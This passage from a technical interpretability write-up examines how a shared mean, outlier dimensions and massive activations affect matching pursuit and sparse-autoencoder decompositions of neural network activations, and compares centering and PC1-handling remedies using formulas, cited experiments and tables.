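The guarantee can also be weak for centered dictionaries. A single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5, which two related concepts could easily have, lowers the limit for the entire dictionary from about 24 atoms, the best possible in 2,304 dimensions, to one. Tropp therefore calls coherence "a blunt instrument" and also gives a condition based on the sum of an atom's overlaps with several others. This condition is much less strict for dictionaries in which only a few pairs are similar, but it doesn't help with a shared mean, which makes nearly all pairs similar.

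Activations are also rarely exact sums of a few atoms. For arbitrary inputs, Tropp shows that the error of OMP after k picks is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k atoms, if k ≤ 1/(3M). With M = 1/48, roughly the best case in 2,304 dimensions, this bound holds for up to 16 atoms, and at 16 it allows an error almost ten times the optimum. *On the optimality of Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm for M-coherent dictionaries* (Livshitz, 2010) lowers the factor to 3 if OMP may pick 2k atoms, but only for k ≤ 1/(20M), which is two atoms at M = 1/48. At M = 0.9, neither bound holds for even one atom.

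### SAE atoms that never fire

The most extensive evidence on how the constant part affects selection comes from SAEs. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on different models and found almost no unused atoms in GPT-2 but 72% in AlphaFold3. Much of the difference was already there before training. At that point the encoder directions were random and the biases were zero, so it is possible to calculate how many atoms never fire.

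The inner product of a random direction of length one with a fixed vector v is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√m in m dimensions. The constant part therefore varies between atoms with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√m, while the content part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√m. An atom with a negative constant part fires only if the content part is large enough on some token to make the total positive. Among N tokens, the largest content part is about C standard deviations, where

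C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. C is 4.26 for N = 100,000 and changes slowly with N, from 3.7 at ten thousand tokens to 4.8 at a million. An atom never fires if its constant part is below −C‖σ‖/√m. Dividing by the standard deviation of the constant part gives the share of such atoms:

P(score never positive) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels, which is why γ is comparable between models of different widths.

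A TopK encoder sets a higher bar, because an atom must be among the k highest of n scores on at least one token. At high γ, nearly the same k atoms have the highest scores on every token, namely those with the largest constant parts. The bar is then t_k standard deviations of the constant part, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and the share of atoms that never reach it is

P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

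For N = 100,000, k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42 and the formulas give:

| γ | Score never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

At very high γ, an atom's score can be positive only if its constant part is positive, so half of the atoms never fire. In a TopK encoder, the share of atoms that never fire approaches 1 − k/n, because the same k = 64 atoms fire on every token.

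Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial 50-dimensional activations, each a sum of 5 out of 100 known directions plus a constant offset in one coordinate. The share of unused atoms rose steadily with γ and stayed close to the curve predicted for scores that are never positive. The TopK formula became accurate above γ ≈ 3. In further artificial data, changing γ through the mean had the same effect as changing it through the spread, which confirms that the effect depends on their ratio.

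They then compared γ, without fitting any parameters, with the share of unused atoms at initialization for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.82 for atoms whose score is never positive and 0.89 for atoms that never enter the top k. These correlations show that γ puts the layers in roughly the right order, but they don't test the predicted percentages, which were too high on some layers. In two protein models, layers with γ between about 5 and 15 had 5 to 15% fewer atoms with permanently negative scores than predicted, because rare tokens with extreme content made some atoms fire. Where the activations were close to normally distributed, the prediction was within 1%. Layers whose variance lies in very few directions can have more unused atoms than γ predicts.

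### What carries over to pursuit

Simon and colleagues tested one-pass encoders, so their percentages don't transfer directly to matching pursuit. Ordinary matching pursuit allows negative coefficients, so it can still pick an atom whose score has a large negative constant part. This removes the 50% loss from negative scores. But some negative coefficients only help to rebuild the mean, so reading them as the absence or opposite of a concept would be a mistake.

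Nonnegative pursuit can't use an atom whose score is negative, so in the first round it has the same limitation as the SAE encoder. With 8,192 random atoms and γ = 8, setting k = 1 in the TopK formula gives a rough estimate that only about seven atoms would ever be picked first across 100,000 tokens. Later rounds are less predictable because the scores change after each pick. Once the selected atoms reconstruct most of the mean, an atom that points away from the mean can get a positive score. But if no small group of atoms can reconstruct the mean, pursuit may reach its limit of k atoms first.

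With a frozen SAE decoder, subtracting the decoder bias before pursuit may leave almost the entire mean in x. In AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the bias had captured less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 training steps. In artificial data with a high γ, the active atoms learned to reconstruct the mean much faster than the bias did. The dictionary may also contain atoms that never fired, which receive no training signal unless the SAE has a special loss for them. Pursuit can still pick these atoms, even though their directions may be close to their random starting values. Removing them from the dictionary beforehand avoids this.

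Direct evidence from pursuit on language models is limited. *From Flat to Hierarchical* includes a preliminary test of MP-SAE on a small language model trained on children's stories, but it standardizes the activations with a population mean and standard deviation, so it can't show how a large mean affects pursuit. Dawlah and colleagues ran nonnegative pursuit on raw activations, and the top atoms were a mixture of tokenizer noise and grammatical vocabulary, such as "noun" and "pronoun" in Gemma-3-27B-IT and "verb" in Qwen3.6-27B. A shared mean could produce this pattern by favoring the same few atoms whatever the text is about. Other possible causes include the atoms' unequal lengths and the content of the prompts, since the study is about how models bind words to roles.

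## Centering: which mean to subtract, and from what

Centering replaces the activation x with x − m before pursuit starts, where m is a fixed reference vector. With the content written as s = x − μ, the score of an atom d in the first round becomes

⟨d, x − m⟩ = ⟨d, μ − m⟩ + ⟨d, s⟩

Subtracting m leaves every token with a constant offset of μ − m, where μ is the true mean. If m equals μ, the offset is zero and the pick depends only on the content, but a poor estimate of μ can recreate the problem that centering should solve. With N independent tokens, the estimated mean is off by about ‖σ‖/√N from sampling alone, which is 10% of ‖σ‖ for 100 tokens and 1% for 10,000. The real error is larger because tokens from the same text resemble each other.

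### What a coefficient means after centering

Matching pursuit on x − m gives x ≈ m + Σ cᵢdᵢ. The atoms describe how the activation x differs from m, so reconstructing x requires adding m back.

The coefficients change as well. Suppose the network builds activations as x = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where b is a fixed offset and only a few of the strengths zᵢ are above zero for any token. If z̄ᵢ is the average strength of concept i over all tokens, the mean is b + Σ z̄ᵢdᵢ, and

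x − μ = Σ (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)dᵢ

A concept that appears with strength 5 on 40% of tokens has an average strength of 2. After centering, its coefficient should be 3 where it is present and −2 where it is absent. A negative coefficient on a common concept may therefore mean only that the concept is absent, and nonnegative pursuit cannot produce negative coefficients. For a concept that appears with the same strength on one token in a thousand, the average is 0.005 and centering makes almost no difference.

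Subtracting b instead of μ would preserve the original strengths. But b can't be read directly from the activations, because their average also includes the concepts' average strengths.

### Learned biases and projections

SAEs estimate b during training as the decoder bias, and MP-SAE also subtracts a learned bias before pursuit. How well this works depends on γ. In artificial data, Simon and colleagues found that the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 training steps when γ was 5 or less. At γ ≈ 20 it reached only about 90% after two million steps, and at γ of 30 or more only 50 to 70%.

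The bias learns the mean slowly partly because the atoms compete with it. When Simon and colleagues froze all atoms at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but with trainable atoms it had reached only 87% after a million steps. The atoms learn the mean first, which leaves little error for the bias to correct. The same could happen in MP-SAE, because an atom along the mean would be selected first on almost every token. Setting the bias to the center of the activations before training avoids the problem and adds no computation during training.

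Another option is to project out the mean direction, replacing x with x − ⟨x, μ̂⟩μ̂, where μ̂ is μ scaled to length one. This removes the mean even when tokens contain different amounts of it, whereas subtraction removes the same amount from every token. But projection also deletes any content along μ̂. Take the earlier dictionary with a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0, 1), let μ = (10, 0), and let the content be 3a, so x = (11.8, 2.4). Subtracting μ leaves (1.8, 2.4), and pursuit correctly picks a with coefficient 3. Projection leaves (0, 2.4), on which a scores 1.92 and b scores 2.4, so pursuit wrongly picks b. Projecting the atoms as well doesn't help, because a and b then point in the same direction.

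Subtracting a mean leaves the variance unchanged, but projecting out the mean direction can remove most of it. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds nearly all the variance and almost coincides with the mean direction, the projection removes more than 83% of the variance. Much of that comes from a few extreme tokens, but the projection also removes the ordinary tokens' variation along that direction.

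### How spikes contaminate the mean

Suppose one coordinate is 3,000 on the first token of every 128-token text and varies around zero on the other tokens. The first token then raises the coordinate's mean by 3,000/128, or about 23. Subtracting this mean gives the other 127 tokens a false offset of about −23 and only reduces the first token's value to 2,977.

Whether −23 matters depends on how large the content's coefficients are. If the activation has 2,304 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the content has a length of about 48. If the content is spread equally over 50 orthogonal atoms, each has a coefficient of about 6.8. An atom along the spiking coordinate, which a dictionary trained to reconstruct the spikes probably contains, would score −23 on ordinary tokens, so ordinary MP would pick it first on nearly every token. Nonnegative pursuit would not pick it, but would be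 more likely to pick any atom that points the opposite way. In texts of 1,024 tokens, the same spike would move the mean by only 3.

The geometric median is much less sensitive to spikes. It is the point m with the smallest sum of distances to all tokens, while the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. At the geometric median,

Σ (xᵢ − m) / ‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0

Each token contributes a vector of length one to this sum, however far away it is. In the example, the spiking token contributes about 1 along its coordinate. If m moves by δ in that direction, each of the 127 ordinary tokens, at a distance of about 48, contributes about −δ/48. The contributions cancel when 127δ/48 = 1, so δ is about 0.4. With a spike of 30,000, the mean would be off by 234, but the geometric median would still be off by about 0.4. Corrupted tokens can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far as long as they make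 up less than half of the tokens.

Weiszfeld's algorithm finds the geometric median by repeatedly averaging the token activations, each weighted by one over its distance from the current estimate. Simon and colleagues ran it on 500 tokens per model. On 15 of their 19 models, the result was close to the ordinary mean. On the other four, extreme tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of those four, the two vectors also pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.29 and 0.72.

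For each of these four models, they compared the two centers at the layer where the choice mattered most. The table gives the share of atoms in an untrained TopK SAE that never fired on 100,000 tokens:

| Model and layer | Geometric median | Mean | No centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 0.0% | 89.0% | 55.1% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 0.0% | 88.3% | 34.5% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 0.0% | 91.7% | 57.6% |
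| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 2.3% | 59.0% | 87.6% |

On three of the four models, subtracting the ordinary mean was worse than not centering at all. The false offset from subtracting it would also distort the first round of matching pursuit.

Trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme tokens, and the median of each coordinate worked about equally well. A trimmed mean requires a cutoff, and coordinate-wise medians depend on the choice of axes. The geometric median has neither drawback. It takes little enough compute to calculate alongside the mean, and a large difference between the two is a sign of contamination. But subtracting even a perfect center does not remove the spikes or the variance they cause.

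### When to center the atoms

Atoms need centering only if they contain the mean themselves. Stored activations do. Each such atom is μ + sᵢ, where sᵢ is the content of the stored token, so a raw decomposition x = Σ cᵢ(μ + sᵢ) contains the mean Σcᵢ times. Subtracting μ from both sides gives

x − μ = Σ cᵢsᵢ + (Σcᵢ − 1)μ

The raw coefficients therefore reconstruct the content correctly only if they sum to one. Centering x but not the atoms is worse, because the coefficients would then have to sum to zero, which nonnegative coefficients can do only if they are all zero. With both centered, x − μ = Σ cᵢsᵢ and the sum of the coefficients doesn't matter.

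In the earlier example with μ = (10, 0, 0) and two stored activations, raw pursuit with refitting recovered only about half of each concept. After centering, the atoms point along (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the token is (0, 3, 3), and pursuit gives both atoms a coefficient of 3 with no error.

The subtraction has to come before scaling the atoms to length one. The stored activation (10, 3, 0) becomes (0.96, 0.29, 0) when scaled, and subtracting μ from that gives (−9.04, 0.29, 0), which points almost directly opposite to the mean. ITDA dictionaries contain scaled activations, so a user has to recompute the originals from the recorded prompts before centering. Stored activations very close to μ are best left out, since little remains after the subtraction and scaling it to length one mostly amplifies noise. The published ITDA results come from raw activations, so they don't measure how much centering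 would improve the decompositions.

SAE decoder directions should not be centered. They already describe deviations from the bias, and subtracting μ from each would turn Σ zᵢdᵢ ≈ x − b into

Σ zᵢ(dᵢ − μ) ≈ x − b − (Σzᵢ)μ

and add a multiple of the mean that was not there before. If μ is much longer than the atoms, the centered atoms would also all point in nearly the same direction, away from μ.

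The matching vector to subtract from x is the decoder bias b. If ‖μ − b‖ is a large fraction of ‖μ‖, the bias has captured little of the mean μ, and some atoms have to supply the rest. Subtracting μ instead keeps the mean from influencing which atoms are picked, but the coefficients then measure deviations from each atom's average strength. This can hurt nonnegative pursuit, because an atom active on most tokens needs a negative coefficient wherever it is weaker than average.

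Subtracting one activation from another cancels their shared mean, because (μ + s₁) − (μ + s₂) = s₁ − s₂. Steering vectors are usually differences of this kind, computed as the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Subtracting μ from such a difference adds a −μ term that wasn't there before, whether the vector is an atom or the input to pursuit. The means cancel only if both activations come from the same model and layer and from similar positions. Otherwise, the difference between the two means remains.

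The J-lens directions for vocabulary tokens describe how a change in the activation affects the output. They don't contain μ, so only x needs centering. They may still share a component, since adding the same vector to every token's output weights shifts all output scores equally and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. That component would still affect pursuit.

| Dictionary | Subtract from the activation | Subtract from the atoms |
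|---|---|---|
| SAE or MP-SAE atoms | learned bias | nothing |
| Stored activations | mean or geometric median | the same vector, before scaling |
| Differences between activations | mean or geometric median | nothing |
| Vocabulary directions | mean, geometric median or mean of a comparison set | nothing |
| Text embeddings, for decomposing an image | image mean | text mean |

If the input is itself a difference between activations, nothing should be subtracted from it.

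### Separate means for images and text

The last row of the table needs two means because CLIP places images and texts in different parts of its embedding space. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* measured average cosines on MSCOCO, a standard data set of captioned photos, and found about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. CLIP embeddings have length one, so an average cosine of 0.3 implies that the mean accounts for about 30% of the squared length. The near-zero average between images and captions implies that the image mean and the text mean are roughly orthogonal. A sum of text embeddings with nonnegative weights therefore adds a text mean that the image doesn't contain, and can hardly reconstruct the image mean.

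*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* subtracts the mean MSCOCO image embedding from each image embedding and the mean concept embedding from each concept in the dictionary, then rescales both to length one. After the decomposition, it adds the image mean back and rescales again. With this procedure, the average cosine is zero among image embeddings, among concept embeddings, and between the two.

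Subtracting a single pooled mean would not achieve this, because it would leave half the difference between the two means in every image and the opposite half in every text. With the cosines above, these offsets would lower the inner product between an image and a concept by 0.15 on average, so nonnegative pursuit could reject concepts that are present.

Leaving out the separate centering worsened all three measures: classification accuracy, similarity to the original embedding, and agreement between the selected concepts and human captions. The solver was a nonnegative Lasso, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. It relies on the same inner products between atoms and remainder as matching pursuit, so separate centering should help matching pursuit too.

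Centering also made the dictionary less coherent. The average cosine between a word and its antonym fell from 0.72 to 0.14 across 71 pairs. The average cosine between a concept and its negation with "not" fell only from 0.87 to 0.61, so a shared mean was not the main reason for their similarity.

The same work decomposed the image mean to see what the subtraction removes. The decomposition gave "closeup", "flickr" and "posed" with the original concepts, and "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post" with the centered ones. These words mostly describe photographs in general, so little specific content seems to be lost. But some photos are more posed than others, and after centering, the coefficient of "posed" is relative to a typical MSCOCO photo.

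The difference in means explains most of the gap between image and text embeddings, but not all of it. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, trained matching-pursuit SAEs on embeddings from six models of this type and found that the two distributions still didn't match after the difference in means was removed. Atoms active for only one kind of input accounted for the rest of the gap, and a few very strong ones acted as biases for images or for text. Removing all of these single-modality atoms closed the gap without harming performance.

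Dhimoïla and colleagues also point out that most earlier attempts to close the gap by shifting the means made the embeddings worse at matching images with text. This doesn't contradict the benefit of centering for decomposition, where the image mean is subtracted first and added back at the end.

Pursuit can partly make up for missing centering by using some picks to remove the means. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that MP-SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of images and captions learned many more atoms that respond to both than ordinary SAEs did. The proposed explanation is that the first picks remove what is specific to images or text, which leaves the shared content for later picks. Dhimoïla and colleagues found strong atoms that respond only to images or only to text, which fits this explanation. But the MP-SAEs used only five atoms per embedding, so removing an offset takes at least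 a fifth of the picks, and subtracting the right mean first would have made this unnecessary.

### How much centering helps trained dictionaries

The largest experiments on centering come from Simon and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs with and without it on language, vision, protein and genomic models. The centered SAEs started with their bias at the geometric median. On ESM3, 83% of the uncentered SAE's atoms were unused before training, compared with hardly any of the centered SAE's. On AlphaFold3, centering lowered the share of unused atoms from 98% to less than 5%. It changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low, as we would expect if the mean causes the problem.

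At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of the atoms in the uncentered SAE were still unused after training alone. Adding an auxiliary loss designed to revive unused atoms reduced this to about 25%. In the centered SAE, the share of unused atoms stayed near zero throughout training.

To test whether the additional atoms were useful, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database at least one atom could detect with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.) Each SAE used 16 atoms per token:

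| Atoms in the dictionary | Concepts found, uncentered | Concepts found, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size, partly because more of its atoms were in use. In a similar uncentered SAE with 8,192 atoms, only about 1,400 were in use, so the largest uncentered dictionary may have had fewer atoms in use than the smallest centered one.

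In artificial data with known directions and γ = 40, the average cosine between each true direction and the closest learned atom was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. Centering thus improved the atoms themselves, which would also help pursuit on a frozen dictionary. Centering the activations only after training can't restore directions that the SAE never learned.

Centering still left most atoms unused on Evo1, the genomic model with nearly all its variance in four components. It reduced the share of unused atoms before training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still unused after training. Even with the mean removed, the few atoms aligned with those four components had the highest scores on every token.

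### Centering on a comparison set

A dataset mean removes only what all tokens share. A narrower reference can also remove what a particular kind of input has in common. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, used this approach on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When the model answers "bicycle" to a question about an object, they take its activation h and subtract the average activation for other objects under the same question:

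Δz = h − average over the other concepts c′ of (mean activation for c′)

The comparison mean weights each concept equally, however many images it has. Suppose h = μ + g + s, where μ is the dataset mean, g is what all answers to this question have in common, and s is specific to the bicycle. Subtracting the dataset mean leaves g + s, so pursuit may pick atoms for "object" or "question". Subtracting the comparison mean also removes g, leaving s minus the average of the other concepts' specific parts. If all the specific parts are equally long and orthogonal, that average has 1/n of the squared length of s for n comparison concepts. It is minor with ten concepts, but as long as s with only one.

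Huang and Wang then run nonnegative OMP on Δz. The atoms are unit-length J-lens directions for tokens that contain at least one letter. For a bicycle, the first 15 atoms included "bicycle", "bike" and "road". The next ten included "riders" and "handle", and the ten after that included "gravel" and "fork". For the Canadian flag, "maple" had one of the five largest coefficients, although it ranked 116th when Huang and Wang scored the vocabulary directly on the activation.

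They tested the method at decoder layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B, on 100 questions about photos and on 46 national flags. The selected atoms reconstructed the centered activation much better than sets of word forms for the same concept, such as "bicycles" and "bike". Pursuit selects atoms to reduce this error, so the advantage is unsurprising and doesn't show that every atom is meaningful.

The atoms describe how the bicycle compares with the other objects. "Road" means that the bicycle's activation lies further along the "road" direction than the average for the other objects, not that the model represents a road in the picture. If the other objects were all cars and trucks, "road" might not appear at all. Because the coefficients can't be negative, the list leaves out whatever the bicycle has less of than the other objects do on average.

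Huang and Wang also tested centering without pursuit by ranking all vocabulary tokens on the activations of image patches. For almost every image, tokens such as "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks ranked near the top. After they subtracted the average over a set of ordinary photographs, "bicycle" ranked much higher for a picture of a bicycle, and the generic tokens tended to drop out. At the position just before the answer, the ranking worked well even without centering.

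Their word lists look far more specific than the tokenizer noise and grammatical terms that Dawlah and colleagues obtained from raw activations. Centering probably contributed, but the two studies also differ in models, inputs and atom lengths, and requiring tokens to contain a letter removes some of the noise directly. Running pursuit on the same activations with and without centering would isolate its effect.

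## Handling outlier dimensions and massive activations

Centering removes offsets that are the same on every token, but it leaves spikes on a few tokens almost intact. In the earlier example, where one coordinate is 3,000 on the first token of every 128-token text, centering only lowers that value to 2,977, and the coordinate holds 97% of the variance. Real models behave similarly. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean of five million activations before training their SAEs, and PC1 still held up to 99.9% of the variance.

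Pursuit decomposes each token separately, so a spike on one token can affect others only through something computed from many tokens, such as a contaminated mean or a dictionary trained on the spikes. On the token with the spike, the damage depends on whether the dictionary has an atom in the spike's direction.

### A spike without a matching atom

If an atom points exactly along the spike, the first pick removes the spike completely. Otherwise each pick removes only part of it. When the best atom has a cosine of β with the remainder, subtracting its contribution leaves √(1 − β²) of the remainder's length. If β is the same at every step, the length after m picks is

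‖r‖ = (1 − β²)^(m/2) · ‖x‖

*A Geometrical Study of Matching Pursuit Parametrization* (2008) gives this formula as an upper bound, where β is the worst-case cosine between a direction and its best-matching dictionary element. For β = 0.3, each pick leaves at most 95.4% of the remainder's length, so MP needs at most about 98 picks to shrink the remainder to 1% of its original length. For β = 0.1, the limit rises to more than 900 picks.

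In the example, 64 picks at β = 0.3 would shrink the spike from 2,977 to about 146. The token's content has a length of about 48, so even the last picks would mostly describe what is left of the spike.

OMP usually reaches a given error in fewer picks than plain MP because it refits all coefficients after each pick. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit* (Klusowski and Siegel, 2023) shows that, for targets that can be represented with coefficients of limited total size, the error of plain MP can in the worst case fall only as fast as n^(−0.182) after n picks, while other greedy variants reach n^(−0.5). At these rates, halving the error takes about 45 times as many picks with plain MP and four times as many with the other variants. The proof uses a specially constructed dictionary, so plain MP may do much better on real ones.

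Even a tiny overlap with the spike can determine which atom MP selects. An atom with a cosine of 0.01 to the spike gets a score of about 30 from it, while a typical content atom in the example has a coefficient of 6.8. A spike exactly orthogonal to every atom would do less harm. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that MP converges only to the part of the activation that the atoms can span. The part outside the span doesn't affect any score, but it can keep the remainder above an error threshold no matter how many iterations MP runs.

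### How SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan found that SAEs rarely learn a single atom along PC1, even though the activations they are trained on include the spikes. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, with four times as many atoms as dimensions and 64 active atoms per token. They repeated the training for each model with different random seeds, usually five, and counted an atom as recurring in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it.

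Whether an atom recurred depended on its squared cosine with PC1. Atoms with a value below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate for the dictionary. Atoms above 0.6 recurred in every run, but five of the ten models had none, four had one and Gemma-2-2B had two. Each model had 38 to 106 atoms in between, which recurred at rates of only 0 to 2.6%. Delisle and Tan call these atoms tiles, because together they cover PC1 although none points along it.

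Tiles make up about 1% of the atoms in use, but they have large effects on the model. Delisle and Tan measured an atom's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. In the five worst-affected models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important atoms did not recur in another run, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected not to recur among 50 atoms chosen at random.

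Spiking tokens also use up nearly the whole budget of active atoms. The table shows how many of the 64 had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1:

| Model | Share of tokens with very long activations | PC1-aligned atoms on those tokens | PC1-aligned atoms on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 63.1 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 62.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 63.2 | 26.9 |

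Tokens with high-norm activations have about one active atom left for everything other than PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even ordinary tokens use 27 of their 64 atoms on directions that overlap with PC1.

### Why many decompositions fit equally well

Suppose the spike is x = (1000, 0) and the dictionary contains the tiles t₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and t₂ = (0.6, −0.8). Adding the two tiles with equal coefficients of about 833 reconstructs x exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. Pairs at other angles to the spike also work, with different coefficients. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the second coordinate can lie along any direction perpendicular to the spike. Infinitely many pairs therefore reconstruct x exactly, and two runs can end up with very different tiles.

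The cancellation also explains the tiles' apparent importance. Removing t₁ alone leaves an error of length 833, with a component of 667 in the second coordinate, where the activation was zero. To test this in four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important atom's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1. This caused 88 to 100% of the damage on average, although the reconstruction of PC1 stayed the same. A high importance score can thus mean that an atom was balancing other atoms, and is weak evidence about the concept the atom stands for.

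A TopK SAE has no reason to prefer one aligned atom over two tiles, because it limits how many atoms are active but not how large their coefficients are. The tiles do need larger coefficients. In the example they add up to 1,667, compared with 1,000 for an atom along the spike. More generally, if x = Σ zⱼdⱼ with nonnegative coefficients and atoms of length one, then

‖x‖ ≤ Σ zⱼ

and the two sides are equal only if every atom used points along x. Adding a penalty β·Σ zⱼ to the training loss (β is now the strength of the penalty) therefore favors a single aligned atom.

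On GPT-2, a penalty with β = 0.3 raised the recurrence of the 50 most important atoms from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active atoms and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. An older type of SAE, which always penalizes coefficient size, had recurrence rates of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested.

However, the penalty didn't work quite as the two-tile example suggests. The number of partly aligned atoms in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73% of the 50 most important atoms. But 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before. The penalty apparently made runs divide PC1 among atoms in similar ways, without reducing it to one atom. It also needs careful tuning. In separate GPT-2 runs with gradient clipping, the same β left only 53 atoms in use.

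### Which of these findings apply to pursuit

Apart from ties, pursuit on a fixed dictionary always returns the same atoms for the same activation, so the recurrence results don't describe pursuit itself. They matter if the dictionary comes from an SAE trained on spikes, because another training run would have produced different tiles, and pursuit would return different atoms for the same token.

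Pursuit also differs from an SAE in how it chooses between tiles and an aligned atom. If the dictionary contains both, the aligned atom scores highest on a spike, so pursuit picks it first without any penalty. If the dictionary contains only tiles, plain MP handles them badly unless they are perpendicular. In the example they are not, so MP picks t₁ with coefficient 600, leaving (640, −480), and then t₂ with coefficient 768, leaving (179, 134). OMP finds the exact solution after two picks.

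The problem is worse if the dictionary contains t₁ and a concept atom u = (0, 1), but not t₂. OMP then returns 1,667t₁ − 1,333u. The reconstruction is perfect, but u gets a large negative coefficient on a token where its concept is absent. Nonnegative pursuit avoids this by stopping after t₁, but leaves 64% of the squared length unexplained.

Pursuit should also use up picks on the spike with any other dictionary that lacks an atom well aligned with it, because pursuit selects atoms by inner product. Vocabulary directions probably lack such an atom, since they describe effects on the model's output and were not fitted to reconstruct spikes. Dawlah and colleagues ran pursuit on tokens that name a person and on the last token of a sentence, which avoids spikes on the first token but not necessarily spikes elsewhere.

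Dictionaries of stored activations reconstruct spikes better. In those of Leask and colleagues, a spiking activation is very likely to become an atom, because the existing atoms reconstruct it badly. The spiking dimensions keep nearly the same proportions from one spike to the next, so this atom fits later spikes well. But its label is misleading. In the example, content makes up less than 2% of the atom's length, so a large coefficient shows that the atom's source token and the new token both spike, not that their texts are similar.

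Dictionaries learned through pursuit, such as those of the MP-SAE, are harder to predict. Plain MP can reconstruct a spike exactly from two tiles in two rounds only if the tiles are perpendicular, so fewer pairs give an exact reconstruction than in a TopK SAE. Delisle and Tan tested only SAEs with one-pass encoders, so it is unknown whether training would then converge to a single aligned atom.

### Four remedies

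The remedies differ in how many picks they save and in what they discard:

| Remedy | Picks that still go to PC1 | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out spiking tokens | none | any description of those tokens |
| Add PC1 to the dictionary | usually one per spiking token | nothing |
| Remove PC1 and restore it afterwards | none, if the atoms are projected too | a breakdown of the content along PC1 |
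| Ignore aligned atoms afterwards | up to nearly all on spiking tokens | whatever else those atoms represent |

**Leaving out tokens** is the simplest option if nobody needs the spiking tokens decomposed. Omitting the first position lowered PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where later tokens also spike. Even in Llama, the method depends on the start-of-text token. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without it, omitting the first position lowered the share only from 98% to 91%. Leaving out every token whose activation length exceeds a cutoff is safer, because it finds spikes at any position.

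A dictionary trained without tokens that have massive activations needs the same filter at inference. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs only on tokens whose activation norm was less than ten times the median. On such tokens, these SAEs did about as well as standard ones in three of four models, and worse in Qwen-2.5-7B. When the tokens with massive activations were included again, the squared error in GPT-2 was 3.5 times the total variance, compared with 0.004 times for the standard SAE. Matching pursuit on the same dictionary can't overshoot like this, because no pick increases the residual's norm, but it could still use all its picks on the massive activation.

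**Adding PC1 as an atom** works particularly well for pursuit on a fixed dictionary. The user computes PC1 on centered activations, scales it to unit length and appends it to the dictionary. For nonnegative pursuit, the user also appends its negative, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. On a spiking token, pursuit picks PC1 first. On other tokens, it selects PC1 by the same rule as any other atom.

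The new atom has to match the spike's direction closely. If PC1 has a cosine of 0.999 with the spike, the remainder in the example still has a length of about 133, nearly three times that of the content. The remainder is therefore worth checking after the first pick. If it is still unusually long, the average of the centered spiking activations may be a better atom.

Delisle and Tan tried the same idea in SAEs. They started one atom along PC1 in ten GPT-2 runs and let training adjust it. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the recurrence of the 50 most important atoms rose from 5.5% to 68%. But the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, and to 17.4% when they fixed the atom in place. This may be because training left far fewer atoms in use, which can't happen with a fixed dictionary.

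**Removing PC1 and restoring it** treats the direction separately from the dictionary. With v as PC1 scaled to length one, the steps are:

1. Compute the token's coefficient on PC1, c = ⟨v, x − μ⟩.
2. Run pursuit on y = x − μ − cv.
3. Reconstruct the activation as μ + cv plus the selected atoms times their coefficients.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on y and called the method a bypass. In the models where important atoms had recurred less often than average, the recurrence of the top 50 atoms rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also raised prediction loss by a smaller amount than before. The increase was 44% smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.6–11% smaller in eight other models.

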